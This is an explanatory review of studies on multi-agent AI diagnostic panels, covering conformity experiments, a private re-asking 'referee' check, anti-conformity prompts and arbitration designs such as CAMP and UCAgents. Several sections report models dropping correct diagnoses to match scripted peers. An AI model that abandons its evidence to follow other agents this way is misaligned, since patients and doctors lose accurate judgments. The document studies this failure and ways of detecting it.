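Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, tested this more directly by replacing the other panel members with scripted messages. They asked a Gemini 2.5 model each MedQA question alone, then again after two "peers" had both given the same wrong answer without a reason. The model adopted that answer on 15 of 40 questions, including 12 that it had answered correctly alone.

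A single peer that gave an arbitrary wrong answer changed no answers on 20 questions, though with so few trials the true rate of changed answers could be as high as about 14 percent. One peer can be persuasive if it offers an argument. On a separate set of hard MedQA questions, a single peer that tied its wrong answer to details of the case was followed about 73 percent of the time, roughly as often as two peers that gave a generic reason. Two peers with case-specific reasons were followed 85 percent of the time.

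Tone mattered as well. On 100 questions, the model adopted a confidently worded wrong answer 42 times and a hedged one 14 times.

These results cast doubt on the hope that discussion favors the best-supported diagnosis. In the invented case of the man with chest pain, the surgeon agent has a specific reason to suspect a torn aorta, while the other two agents have only a common diagnosis and their agreement with each other. The experiment suggests that a second agent's agreement can influence a panel as much as the surgeon's evidence.

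The effect was larger with chest X-rays. The researchers showed the model 35 images with harmless marks added and asked whether a particular finding was present. Alone, the model gave the wrong reading 40 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the mark. After two peer "radiologists" had given that reading, the model gave it 97 to 100 percent of the time. The images came from only ten patients, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

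A test on unaltered X-rays is easier to interpret. The model had to say whether a medical device was present in each of 150 images, all of which showed one. It answered correctly on 143 when it worked alone. After two peers described as senior radiologists said there was no device, it gave the wrong answer on 85 of those 143. A false message from an automated screening system, with no peers involved, changed its answer on only one of the 150.

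A device on an X-ray is usually easy to see, and the model had already shown that it could see it, so its failures in the second test did not come from a lack of skill at reading the image. But the peers were scripted to be wrong every time and to agree completely, which real colleagues rarely do. The test is therefore better evidence of how easily the model can be swayed than of how often a working panel would sway it.

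### Asking an agent again in private

If an agent has changed its answer to match its peers, asking it again without them may reveal the answer it would have given on its own. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues built a check on this idea and called it a referee. The referee records the answer that the peers support, then gives the agent the same case again without the discussion. It raises a flag if the agent agreed with the peers in the group but answers differently alone. The check can be run without the correct diagnosis.

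On the 35 marked X-rays, the referee was right 88 percent of the time when it flagged an agent for switching to its peers' answer, and it caught 79 percent of all such switches. On 91 images from another hospital that the model had first read correctly, it was right 77 percent of the time and caught 75 percent of switches. The second result is less certain because an independent rerun produced different outcomes from those recorded on about half of the 417 cases in the full set. The researchers attribute this to a change in how their software drew the added marks.

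In another test, a model read only the discussion and judged whether an agent had given way. On text, it caught 93 percent of the switches with no false alarms. On X-rays, it flagged almost every case, because it had no access to the image and the peers' reading was always the same. A reviewer who receives only a written discussion may have the same difficulty.

The referee flags changes of answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong. In a control test where both peers gave the correct answer, it raised seven flags in 65 cases. Under the referee's rule, each flag meant the agent had answered incorrectly in private and correctly in the group. A hospital that treated every flag as a sign of conformity would therefore discard changes that had corrected an error.

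If agents vote before discussion begins, their first votes already provide most of this information. Asking them again in private is mainly useful when an agent sees other opinions before giving its own.

### Telling agents not to conform

In the scripted tests, telling agents to think for themselves appears to make them less likely to adopt their peers' wrong answers. On 120 hard MedQA questions, the Gemini model adopted the peers' wrong answer 64 percent of the time with no special instruction. A warning that peers may be mistaken lowered that to 37 percent, and presenting the discussion as a critical review lowered it to 12 percent.

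But in those tests the peers were always wrong, so an agent that ignored everyone would have scored perfectly. Panel members also need to accept correction when a colleague is right.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open models a question twice, first alone and then after four other "assistants" had all given a different answer. They recorded whether a model that had been right kept its answer when the assistants were wrong (resistance), and whether a model that had been wrong accepted the correction when the assistants were right (receptivity).

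With no special instruction, the models changed 22.8 percent of their correct answers on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, to match the assistants' wrong ones. The rate was 54.8 percent on a set of hard science questions and 71.0 percent on a test of obscure facts. Models conformed more often when they were less able to check an answer themselves. Model size did not predict how often they conformed.

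The researchers then tried six ways of reducing conformity. The table gives their results on MMLU, averaged over the 23 models.

| Method | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Add a peer who gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Ignore how the others framed their answers | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
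| Change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Work through the question step by step first | 77.5% | 61.8% |

Every method that demanded an immediate answer made the models keep more of their correct answers but accept fewer corrections. The strongest, an instruction to reconsider the question on its merits, raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. Hussain and Nielbo wrote their own "specific reason" instruction to try to avoid this tradeoff, but it didn't work. The assistants' messages contained no reasons, so the model could not distinguish a wrong group from a right one. An instruction could make it trust the group less, but not specifically when the group was wrong.

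The strongest instruction would leave an agent with more correct answers only if the agent were right against its peers about twice as often as they were right against it. On the Qwen3-32B panel, the lone agent was right on about 61 splits and the majority on about 133. At the rates in the table, the instruction would preserve about five of the lone agent's correct answers but prevent about 20 corrections of its wrong ones. This is an illustration, because the two studies used different models and questions, but the imbalance is large.

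Working through the question first was the exception, as the last row of the table shows. Across all of MMLU, its gains in resistance and receptivity were small enough to be due to chance. The gains were clear on the 20 subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, with resistance rising by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Neither changed much on the 37 subjects that depend mainly on recall, where the researchers placed clinical knowledge, professional medicine and anatomy.

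This doesn't settle the question for diagnosis, because the recall group also includes world religions and marketing, and the averages don't show medicine separately. Some diagnostic questions also require reasoning, such as whether a heart attack could explain a difference in blood pressure between a patient's arms. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or using a tool would help more than reasoning alone, because it brings in evidence the panel did not supply, but they have not tested this.

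Making a lone dissenting agent more stubborn would not change the result of a majority vote. If the surgeon agent refuses to abandon aortic dissection, heart attack still wins two to one. The surgeon's diagnosis can win only if another agent accepts it, and an instruction that makes every agent harder to persuade probably makes that less likely. But such an instruction can keep the disagreement visible until the end, so that an arbitrator can examine it.

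## How does a senior agent overrule the majority, and what has it recovered?

In CAMP (Case-Adaptive Multi-agent Panel), specialist agents judge each case without reading each other's opinions, which keeps disagreement visible. An "attending physician" agent reads their reasons only when they openly disagree. Lu and colleagues presented the system in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They give the full rules for overruling a majority but report much less about how often overruling helped.

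### From the first judgment to the votes

The attending agent starts with the patient's notes and a list of candidate diagnoses. Before it recruits other agents, it picks the diagnoses it accepts with high or medium confidence. CAMP stores this first judgment for possible use later.

The same model then acts as a chief physician. It sums up the patient's main problems in a sentence or two, recruits exactly three specialists, and gives each one a role and a sentence on what evidence to look for.

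Lu and colleagues compared these choices with the hospital service that had treated each patient. Psychiatrists made up 70 percent of the specialists chosen for psychiatric patients. For neurology, neurosurgery and orthopedic patients, the matching specialty made up 35 to 41 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that the panels are clinically plausible, but not as proof that they diagnose better. A close match also leaves little room for a different point of view. On average, about two of the three specialists chosen for each psychiatric patient were psychiatrists.

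Each specialist then votes to keep or refuse each candidate diagnosis, or abstains. With each vote it gives a confidence between 0 and 1, a quotation from the notes, a short reason, and whether the diagnosis falls within its specialty. The quotation preserves details that a summary might drop. In the invented case of the man with chest pain, the surgeon agent would quote the two blood pressure readings, so the arbitrator would see them even if no other agent had mentioned them.

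### Which votes reach the arbitrator

Let K be the number of specialists who vote to keep a diagnosis, R the number who refuse it and N the number who abstain. CAMP applies these rules to each diagnosis separately:

- If R = 0 and K > N, it accepts the diagnosis.
- If K = 0 and R > N, it rejects the diagnosis.
- If K or R is 0 and neither is larger than N, it uses the attending agent's first judgment (the "fallback").
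- If K and R are both at least 1, it sends the diagnosis to arbitration.

Three specialists can produce ten different tallies.

| Keep | Refuse | Abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Accepted |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Accepted |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | Rejected |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Rejected |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | First judgment |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | First judgment |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | First judgment |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Arbitration |
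| 1 | 2 | 0 | Arbitration |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Arbitration |

A plain vote would reject a diagnosis that one agent keeps and two refuse, but CAMP sends it to the arbitrator. So if the surgeon agent keeps aortic dissection and the other two agents refuse it, the arbitrator still reviews it. CAMP also sends a diagnosis to arbitration when two agents keep it and one refuses, so the arbitrator can remove a diagnosis that most of the panel wrongly accepted.

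The attending agent also serves as the arbitrator, with a new prompt. It receives the notes and the specialists' quotations, reasons and confidence levels, and it must include or exclude each contested diagnosis. Its instructions are to check the quotations against the notes and disregard any claim it cannot verify. The prompt contains no instruction to favor the majority or the minority.

CAMP rejects a diagnosis that draws three refusals, or two refusals and an abstention, without sending it to the arbitrator, even if the attending agent accepted it in its first judgment. A correct diagnosis can therefore be recovered only if at least one specialist votes for it. An abstention doesn't trigger a review, even if the specialist considered the diagnosis plausible.

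Under CAMP's fallback rule, a correct diagnosis supported by only one specialist can have a better chance if the other specialists refuse it than if they abstain. Suppose the surgeon agent keeps aortic dissection while the cardiologist and the emergency physician abstain because they consider it outside their field. CAMP ignores the surgeon's vote and uses the attending agent's first judgment, formed before that agent read any specialist's reasons. If that judgment left dissection out, CAMP rejects it. If the other two had refused the diagnosis instead, the arbitrator would have read the surgeon's argument.

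### When abstaining helps

Research on elections gives a reason to let panel members abstain. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) showed that a poorly informed voter with no preference between the candidates can do better by abstaining, even when voting takes no effort. One vote matters only when it changes the result, and in those cases it may cancel the vote of someone who knows more.

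How much a group gains when its less informed members abstain depends on the gap in knowledge between them and the expert. Morton and Tyran (2008), in *Let the Experts Decide?*, analyzed a group of three with one expert, who is right with probability p, and two less informed members, each right with probability q. If all three vote independently, the majority is right with probability 2pq(1 − q) + q². If the less informed members abstain, the group is right with probability p.

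If the expert is right 90 percent of the time and each colleague 65 percent, the full vote is right about 83 percent of the time, so the group gains almost seven points when the colleagues abstain. If the expert is right 83 percent of the time and each colleague 79 percent, the full vote is right 90 percent of the time, and the group loses seven points when they abstain. The two methods are equally accurate when p = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²), where p is the expert's accuracy and q is each colleague's. With colleagues at 79 percent, the expert must be right more than 93 percent of the time for the group to gain from their abstaining.

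When a panel runs the same AI model in every role, the gap between "expert" and "non-expert" agents is probably small, which weakens the case for abstaining. CAMP also differs from the model of abstention because its expert doesn't decide when the other two agents abstain.

Morton and Tyran also tested the idea on people. Most groups let the better-informed member decide when that member knew much more than the others. Many of the less informed members still abstained when the difference was small, and their groups did worse than if everyone had voted.

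Language models, by contrast, seem to abstain too rarely. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites earlier research in which leading models almost never abstained when they should have. Explicitly offering the option can help. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), doing so affected medical models more than altering the questions did. CAMP offers its specialists that option, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often the specialists use it.

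Another design treats abstentions as a reason for review. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three agents that settle bets by deciding whether an event happened. The system escalates two-to-one splits, but every agent must answer yes or no, even when the decisive evidence is missing. The researchers propose letting agents abstain and escalating any case with one "yes" and two abstentions. That rule would send the lone surgeon's diagnosis to review, which CAMP does not do.

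### Reviewing only the splits

CAMP saves money by skipping arbitration when the specialists agree, and some evidence suggests that this has little effect on accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, in which the system stopped if the three agents' first answers agreed and otherwise completed the discussion. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure in all six combinations of model and question set, while the average number of model calls fell from nine to between 4.5 and 7.

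On the two-to-one splits, the extra steps gained at most 1.6 points over the first majority vote, even though at least one agent had the right answer in 69 to 93 percent of these cases. The final step in that system repeated the most common vote after discussion at least 90 percent of the time, so it did little arbitration, and CAMP's arbitrator may do better. But sending the right cases for review is not enough if the reviewer can't tell which side is right.

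In another version, Nguyen and colleagues drew five answers from one model and consulted the panel only when fewer than four agreed. On the licensing-exam questions, this was 1.2 to 4.2 points more accurate than consulting the panel every time. It was no more accurate than taking the most common of the five answers without the panel.

Unanimous errors still escape review. Wang and colleagues drew eight answers to each MedQA question from a small model, Qwen3-8B. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them.

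Their system, ProbeGuard, tests such answers by searching for evidence against them and asking the model again. Wrong answers changed 14 to 26.5 percent of the time and correct ones 3 to 5.5 percent. The probe therefore helps distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, although most wrong answers don't change. A similar check in CAMP could send some unanimous refusals to the arbitrator.

### The mastitis case

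Lu and colleagues describe one recovery in detail. A patient had redness and swelling in part of a breast, and the candidate diagnoses included mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. Two specialists rejected mastitis because the patient had no fever or other sign of a body-wide reaction, and imaging showed no abscess or mass. The infectious disease specialist kept it, arguing that local redness and swelling are enough to diagnose early mastitis.

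A vote would have rejected mastitis two to one, but the arbitrator accepted the diagnosis. It treated the redness and swelling as direct evidence of the disease, and fever and an abscess as later complications whose absence is only weak evidence against an early case.

The arbitrator used the same notes but decided what the missing signs meant, a question a vote can't address. Its reasoning is sound if the disease begins without those signs, but doctors disagree about definitions. A clinical protocol from the Academy of Breastfeeding Medicine describes "inflammatory mastitis" as a red, swollen and painful area together with signs such as fever, chills and a fast heartbeat. A commentary, *Does the Academy of Breastfeeding Medicine's Clinical Protocol #36 'The Mastitis Spectrum'*, objects that mastitis simply means inflammation of the breast. The protocol is for breastfeeding patients and may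 not apply to this patient, but under its wording the two refusals were not obviously careless.

The test also made the decision easier than it would be on a ward. Redness and swelling of the breast can come from a skin infection or, rarely, an aggressive cancer. But the researchers took the false candidates from other patients' records, so the list was unlikely to include many diseases that look like mastitis. An arbitrator could do well just by accepting the one diagnosis that involved the breast.

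Giving positive findings more weight than missing ones does not work as a general rule either. The man with chest pain had a slightly raised result on a blood test for heart damage, which is a positive finding for a heart attack. An arbitrator that always applied the rule could accept the heart attack along with the dissection.

In two more arbitrations shown in the paper's appendix, the arbitrator sided with the majority. One concerned the brain aneurysm that a specialist rejected because the artery's name was not in the notes. The arbitrator replied that this specialist had offered no evidence against the location, while the other two had given matching anatomical reasons for it.

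The test itself may have caused that split. To stop agents from copying the answer, the researchers used a language model to remove phrases that named or strongly suggested a diagnosis. A real scan report might well have named the artery.

In the other case, a 65-year-old man who had been drinking vodka during the night was unsteady on his feet. The neurologist and the addiction specialist blamed alcohol, with confidence of 0.7 and 0.9. The vascular surgeon rejected that diagnosis with confidence of 0.6, because the man stumbled to the right and a scan suggested a blocked artery on that side. The arbitrator accepted the alcohol diagnosis, citing the timing of the drinks, the surgeon's lower confidence, and the agreement between the other two specialists.

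The arbitrator's diagnosis matched the discharge record, but two of its reasons, agreement and confidence, are weak when the agents share a model, because an arbitrator that relies on them is partly repeating the majority vote.

### Scores on 2,000 hospital notes

Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 hospital notes. Each note came with 6, 8 or 12 candidate diagnoses, of which one, two or three were correct. About 80 percent of the candidates were false, and about three in five patients had only one correct diagnosis.

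The researchers report two measures, macro F1 and the "perfect rate". F1 combines precision, the share of accepted diagnoses that are correct, with recall, the share of correct diagnoses that the system accepted. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 averages these scores, here apparently over patients, so that each patient counts equally. The perfect rate is the share of patients whose whole list of diagnoses was right.

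F1 can rise while the perfect rate stays the same. Suppose the record for the man with chest pain lists aortic dissection and high blood pressure, and the panel accepts heart attack and high blood pressure. Precision and recall are both 50 percent, so F1 is 50. If the arbitrator recovers the dissection but doesn't remove the heart attack, precision rises to 67 percent and recall to 100, and F1 rises to 80. The perfect rate doesn't change because the list still includes a wrong diagnosis.

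The table compares CAMP with the strongest other method for each model.

| Model | Other method | F1, CAMP | F1, other | Perfect rate, CAMP | Perfect rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Majority vote | 87.50 | 85.84 | 67.10% | 66.55% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Closest competitor | 82.20 | 76.54 | 63.15% | 60.75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Devil's Advocate | 85.10 | 85.56 | 64.20% | 65.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | Single agent | 91.31 | 89.95 | 75.65% | 74.65% |

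With Llama, CAMP got the whole list right for 1,342 of 2,000 patients, and the majority vote did so for 1,331. That difference is very small, and chance alone would often produce it if each system had succeeded on about 100 patients where the other failed. CAMP also used roughly 15,500 tokens (pieces of words) per patient, about two and a half times the vote's 6,300.

CAMP had its largest lead with GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest of the four models. The majority vote scored 74.00 F1 with this model, below a single agent's 75.78. CAMP beat the vote by more than eight points, too much to dismiss as noise, so something in its design helped with this model.

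With Gemma, CAMP came third on F1, behind Devil's Advocate, in which one agent challenges every proposed diagnosis, and MedAgents, which scored 85.34. This contradicts the researchers' statement that CAMP ranked in the top two on F1 with all four models. With GPT-5.4, the researchers compared CAMP only with a single agent, so it was guaranteed a place in the top two. They didn't test a majority vote with GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four models and the one whose result would matter most for a hospital.

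CAMP scored 87.50 with Llama, but the same model with the same number of specialists scored only 69.0 on F1 in the 200-case test of panel size. A gap of more than 18 points is far too large to be chance, so the 200 cases must have been harder or the scoring must have differed. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers also had each system summarize the patient's hospital stay based on the diagnoses it had chosen. A language model ranked the summaries, and CAMP's came first on most measures. These rankings are weak evidence of recovery, since a summary can read well and still leave out the diagnosis that the majority rejected.

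### Did the arbitrator produce the gain?

CAMP differs from the majority vote in several ways. The voting agents had no specialist roles, couldn't abstain and worked from a different prompt. CAMP's specialists had to quote the notes and state their confidence, and the attending agent settled some diagnoses with its first judgment. Any of these differences could account for CAMP's lead over the vote, whether or not the arbitrator helped.

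The choice of prompt seems to affect results far more than the choice between the two systems. Self-consistency and what the researchers called majority voting both take a vote among answers from one model, but they use different prompts. With Llama, self-consistency got the whole list right for 45.05 percent of patients and majority voting for 66.55 percent, a difference of 430 patients.

Part of the reason may be the majority-vote prompt's instruction to reject weakly supported diagnoses, which helps when four in five candidate diagnoses are false. If changing the prompt can shift the result by hundreds of patients, a difference of 11 patients between systems with different prompts can't be attributed to the arbitrator.

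Other systems in the same test also used reviewing agents, and with Llama they did worse than the plain vote. A method with a judge agent got the whole list right for 57.40 percent of patients, Devil's Advocate for 57.20 percent, and MedAgents for 56.70 percent. Adding a reviewer therefore didn't guarantee an improvement, though the reviewing step may not have caused the lower scores, since these systems also had their own prompts.

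A better test would keep the specialists' votes fixed and change only the last step. For each diagnosis that went to arbitration, Lu and colleagues could compare the arbitrator's decision with the answer that most specialists gave. CAMP already stores the votes, so this would need no new model calls, but they report no such test.

They also don't report how many diagnoses went to arbitration or how often the arbitrator overruled the majority, rightly or wrongly. The 11 extra patients could reflect a few correct diagnoses recovered and none lost, or many recovered and almost as many lost.

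Yang and colleagues reported their arbitrator's accuracy on mathematics problems separately for questions where the majority was right and questions where only a minority was. On one set of school-level problems, the arbitrator was right on 97 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second. The mastitis case shows that CAMP's arbitrator can recover a correct diagnosis, but without similar figures for CAMP, we can't tell whether it recovers more correct diagnoses than it overturns.

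### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Lu and colleagues note that their English-language records come from a single American hospital, which may document cases differently from other hospitals. They found that CAMP helps less when a model already does well with other prompting methods. They also warn that performance depends on how each model responds to prompts, so the results may not carry over to models they didn't test. CAMP also makes several model calls per patient, which may be too slow for urgent decisions.

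CAMP's researchers call it a research prototype and say it would need prospective testing, regulatory approval and physician supervision before hospitals could use it. Its records of votes and reasons let a doctor see why it accepted a diagnosis, but the researchers warn that a model's explanation can be fluent and factually wrong. A doctor who reads a persuasive explanation first may find it harder to judge the case independently.

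## Do senior agents and critics improve diagnosis in other clinical systems?

Other research groups have also added a supervisor, chair or critic to a diagnostic system, and most report higher scores than a single agent's. But few of their tests isolate the reviewer's effect, a gap that also makes CAMP's result hard to interpret. Some reviewers make the final decision, while others can only try to persuade the agent that does.

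### A test in which review could not lose a diagnosis

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of review, used 16 cases in which a doctor's bias had led to a wrong diagnosis. In one, the doctors diagnosed heart failure in a woman who had tuberculosis. This choice of cases made review look safer than it is.

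All the agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo. A "junior resident" agent, prompted to make swift assumptions, gave the first diagnosis. A second junior agent played devil's advocate, and a recorder summarized the discussion. One version of the panel added a specialist, and another added a "senior doctor" who pointed out possible biases. The first junior agent then gave the final answer, so the senior doctor could change the diagnosis only by persuading that agent.

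The researchers ran each version five times per case, for a total of 80 runs per version. The first diagnosis was wrong in every run. After discussion, the panel was right in 51 runs with neither extra agent, 55 with the specialist and 61 with the senior doctor.

Every first diagnosis in this test was wrong, so the discussion could not overturn a correct one. A reviewer that rejected every first diagnosis without reading the case would have done no harm here, but it would do a lot of harm on an ordinary ward, where many first diagnoses are right. If a junior doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, a reviewer that corrects 76 percent of the errors, the senior doctor's rate in this test, would recover about 15 diagnoses. If it also talked the junior doctor out of one in five correct diagnoses, it would lose 16, slightly more than it recovered.

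The scoring also favored the discussion. The first answer could contain only one diagnosis, which had to be correct, but the final answer counted as correct if either of two diagnoses was right. In two of the five runs for a patient with thiamine deficiency, the right diagnosis was only the second choice, but all five runs counted as correct.

The comparison between the senior doctor and the specialist is more useful, because both panels had four agents on the same model. The senior doctor's panel was right in six more runs, but with only 16 different cases, chance could easily produce that difference.

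### UCAgents reviews agreement as well as disagreement

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UCAgents*, describe a system with three tiers of review for questions about medical images. It works as follows:

1. Two identical agents look at the image and answer separately.
2. If they agree, a supervisor checks their explanations against the image and gives its own answer. If that answer matches theirs, it becomes final.
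3. If the two agents disagree with each other, or the supervisor disagrees with them, the question goes to a leader. Two critics each look for flaws in one of the competing answers. The leader asks each critic one question, reads the replies and decides.

The leader sees the image, the earlier reports and the critics' arguments. It may overrule everyone and choose an answer that no other agent proposed.

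With GPT-4, UCAgents answered 71.3 percent of questions about pathology slides correctly, compared with 57.9 percent for a single agent with a plain prompt. Feng and colleagues also compared UCAgents with a single agent for each route a question could take.

| Route | UCAgents right | Single agent right |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents agreed and the supervisor confirmed | 73.47% | 61.43% |
| The two agents disagreed and the leader decided | 61.12% | 49.48% |
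| The supervisor disagreed with both and the leader decided | 62.42% | 43.03% |

The leader was right almost 12 points more often than a single agent (second row), but this is not clear evidence that arbitration helps, because the first row shows a gain of just over 12 points without any arbitration. On that route, both agents gave the same answer at the start, and it became the final answer. The overall score implies that roughly four in five questions took this route, so it accounts for about three quarters of the system's advantage over a single agent.

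Agreement can produce a gain without any correction because it filters out unlucky answers. In the earlier example of three independent agents who are each right 70 percent of the time, unanimous answers are right about 93 percent of the time. But if every question is equally hard, another independent agent answering one of those questions would still be right only 70 percent of the time. UCAgents' supervisor reads the earlier answers, so it isn't fully independent, but the same effect probably explains part of the 12-point gain. The agents' more detailed prompts may explain more of it.

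The third row is the most relevant to patients because it includes cases where both first readers were wrong. In one published example, both first readers found no mass on a chest X-ray. The supervisor detected a small nodule at the base of the right lung and sent the case to the leader, who gave the correct answer. CAMP's arbitrator reviews only disagreements, so it would not have received this case.

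In that example, the critic meant to find flaws in "yes, there is a mass" supported it instead, so the leader received two arguments for the same answer. This did no harm, but it would have if the supervisor had reported a nodule that wasn't there.

The third row also compares the leader with a separate single agent rather than with the answer the first two agents had agreed on. It therefore doesn't show how many of their errors the leader corrected or how many of their correct answers the leader reversed.

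Feng and colleagues also describe a case in which all the agents reported branching structures that were not on a pathology slide, and the supervisor confirmed the error. In another case, a critic warned that the quality of a chest X-ray was too poor to judge. The leader still had to choose an answer and chose "abnormal", although its explanation described the lungs as normal.

### Taking parts of the system away

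Feng and colleagues also tested UCAgents with one part removed or changed at a time, using LLaVA-7B, a small open model, on a set of radiology questions.

| Version | Right |
|---|---|
| Full system | 61.03% |
| No supervisor | 57.49% |
| One critic for both answers | 56.45% |
| Agents who support the answers instead of criticizing them | 53.10% |
| The leader asks no questions | 45.43% |
| Single agent | 44.93% |

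Removing the supervisor lowered the system's score by 3.5 points. The full system's score varied by about three points between repeated trials, so the drop could be due to chance.

Removing the leader's questions lowered accuracy by nearly 16 points, a drop much harder to attribute to chance. The system fell back to the level of a single agent, even though the leader still read both critics' reports and made the decision. On the test questions that reached the leader, its accuracy fell from 63 to 36 percent. A plausible reason is that critics can find fault with a correct answer as fluently as with a wrong one, and asking questions lets the leader test whether an objection holds. The size of the drop may be specific to this small model, so the experiment needs repeating with stronger ones.

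Feng and colleagues also compare UCAgents with a majority vote on the licensing-exam questions in MedQA. UCAgents scored 91.2 percent with GPT-4, MDAgents scored 88.7, and the majority vote scored 80.6. The vote was a weak baseline, since a single agent that reasoned step by step scored 82.5.

### Councils of eye specialists

Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, gave the same 100 written eye cases to three "councils" of four models each. One council had leading commercial models, each from a different company, another had faster and cheaper commercial models, and the third had open models.

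The members answered separately, then reviewed and ranked all four answers without knowing who wrote them. The chair, one of the four members, read the case, the answers and the reviews, and wrote the final diagnosis. It did not have to follow the majority or the rankings.

Misaghi and colleagues compared each council with each of its members and counted the diagnoses that only the council or only the member got right. The last two columns of the table are out of 400 because four members each answered 100 cases. These counts follow from the published accuracy and overlap figures.

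| Council | Average member right | Council right | Gained by council | Lost by council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 25 | 8 |
| Fast commercial models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 43 | 5 |
| Open models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 35 | 4 |

The researchers express the same balance in percentages as the "difference in coverage". This is the share of a member's correct diagnoses that the council also got right, minus the share of the council's correct diagnoses that the member also got right. It is positive when the council gained more correct diagnoses than it lost relative to the member. For the leading models, the difference is 97.8% minus 93.4%, or 4.4 percentage points.

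This measure is fairer than a count of recoveries because it includes losses. But it compares the council with individual members, and a plain vote would usually beat them too. Suppose the chair always copies the majority. When three members are right and one is wrong, the chair gains one diagnosis over the member who was wrong and loses none. When only one member is right, the chair loses one diagnosis relative to that member and gains none. Since majorities of good models are usually right, the chair gets a positive score without ever recovering a correct minority diagnosis.

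The councils also gave potentially harmful advice less often. For the leading models, the rate fell from 22.5 to 10.0 percent. Omissions alone, such as a missing diagnosis or treatment step, accounted for 60 percent of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45 percent of the members'. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a council may drop a point that only one member raised, which would be another way of losing a correct minority view. Harm from omissions alone still fell overall, from about 14 to 10 percent of all answers.

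GPT-5.2 alone gave potentially harmful advice in 9 cases, compared with 16 for the council it belonged to. It also gave more complete lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers suspect that weaker members diluted its answers. A hospital that already has access to the strongest member may therefore get worse advice by adding a panel and a chair.

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the answers against the experts' notes. A second model agreed closely with it on which diagnoses were right but only moderately on which answers could cause harm, so the accuracy results are more reliable than the harm results.

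### A supervisor for rare diseases

The supervisor in the Multi-Agent Conversation system has less opportunity to disagree because it decides only after the doctor agents reach a consensus. *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025) reports that, in a test on 302 rare disease cases, the system worked best with GPT-4, four doctor agents and one supervisor.

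The system beat both GPT-4 alone and self-consistency, which takes a vote among one model's own answers. Self-consistency is a stronger comparison than most because it also uses extra computation. But the panel produced more text than self-consistency did, and it added discussion and a supervisor at the same time.

In a later experiment described by Misaghi and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues ran the same kind of system with doctor agents from different companies under a shared supervisor. These mixed panels outperformed single-company panels, finding correct diagnoses that the others missed and discarding relatively few correct ones. Both kinds of panel had a supervisor, so the gain probably came from the variety of opinions.

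### Microsoft's panel and its challenger

In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, a critic can influence which tests the panel orders. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. Another model releases each finding only when the panel requests it.

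One model plays all five doctors on the panel. One ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third watches costs, and a fourth checks for mistakes. The fifth, "Dr. Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. Dr. Challenger cannot overrule the others, because the panel decides by consensus.

A test can settle a disagreement that argument cannot, but CAMP's arbitrator can only reread the notes it has. In the invented case of the man with chest pain, a challenger could ask for a scan of the aorta. If the scan showed a tear, the panel would no longer have to choose between the surgeon's reasoning and the majority's.

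Nori and colleagues ran the panel on OpenAI's o3 model. The panel was right in 81.9 percent of cases and o3 alone in 78.6 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The panel's tests cost less, at $4,735 per case instead of $7,850. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across all the models was 11 percentage points.

The single models' prompt was a few lines long and instructed them to order tests and ask questions. The panel's instructions were to rank the possible diseases, look for contrary evidence and consider the value of each test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions, which a single agent could also follow.

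When Nori and colleagues read cases where the panel and o3 disagreed, they found that the panel looked for contrary evidence and changed course more often than o3 did. They credit both the challenger and the doctor who ranks the diseases. In the one case they describe in detail, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked about hand sanitizer early and diagnosed the patient correctly. The doctor who ranks the diseases had raised the possibility of a poison, so the case is weak evidence that the challenger helped.

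The researchers defined five versions of the system, which differ in the number of panels or in whether the panel can ask questions, order tests or track a budget. The same doctors sit on the panel in every version, so comparing the versions doesn't show what the challenger adds.

The version with several panels is closer to arbitration. The panels work separately on the same case, and a final panel chooses the diagnosis. Accuracy rose to 85.5 percent, a significant improvement over o3 alone. But this version added both more opinions and a final panel to choose among them, so a simple vote among the panels might have been as accurate.

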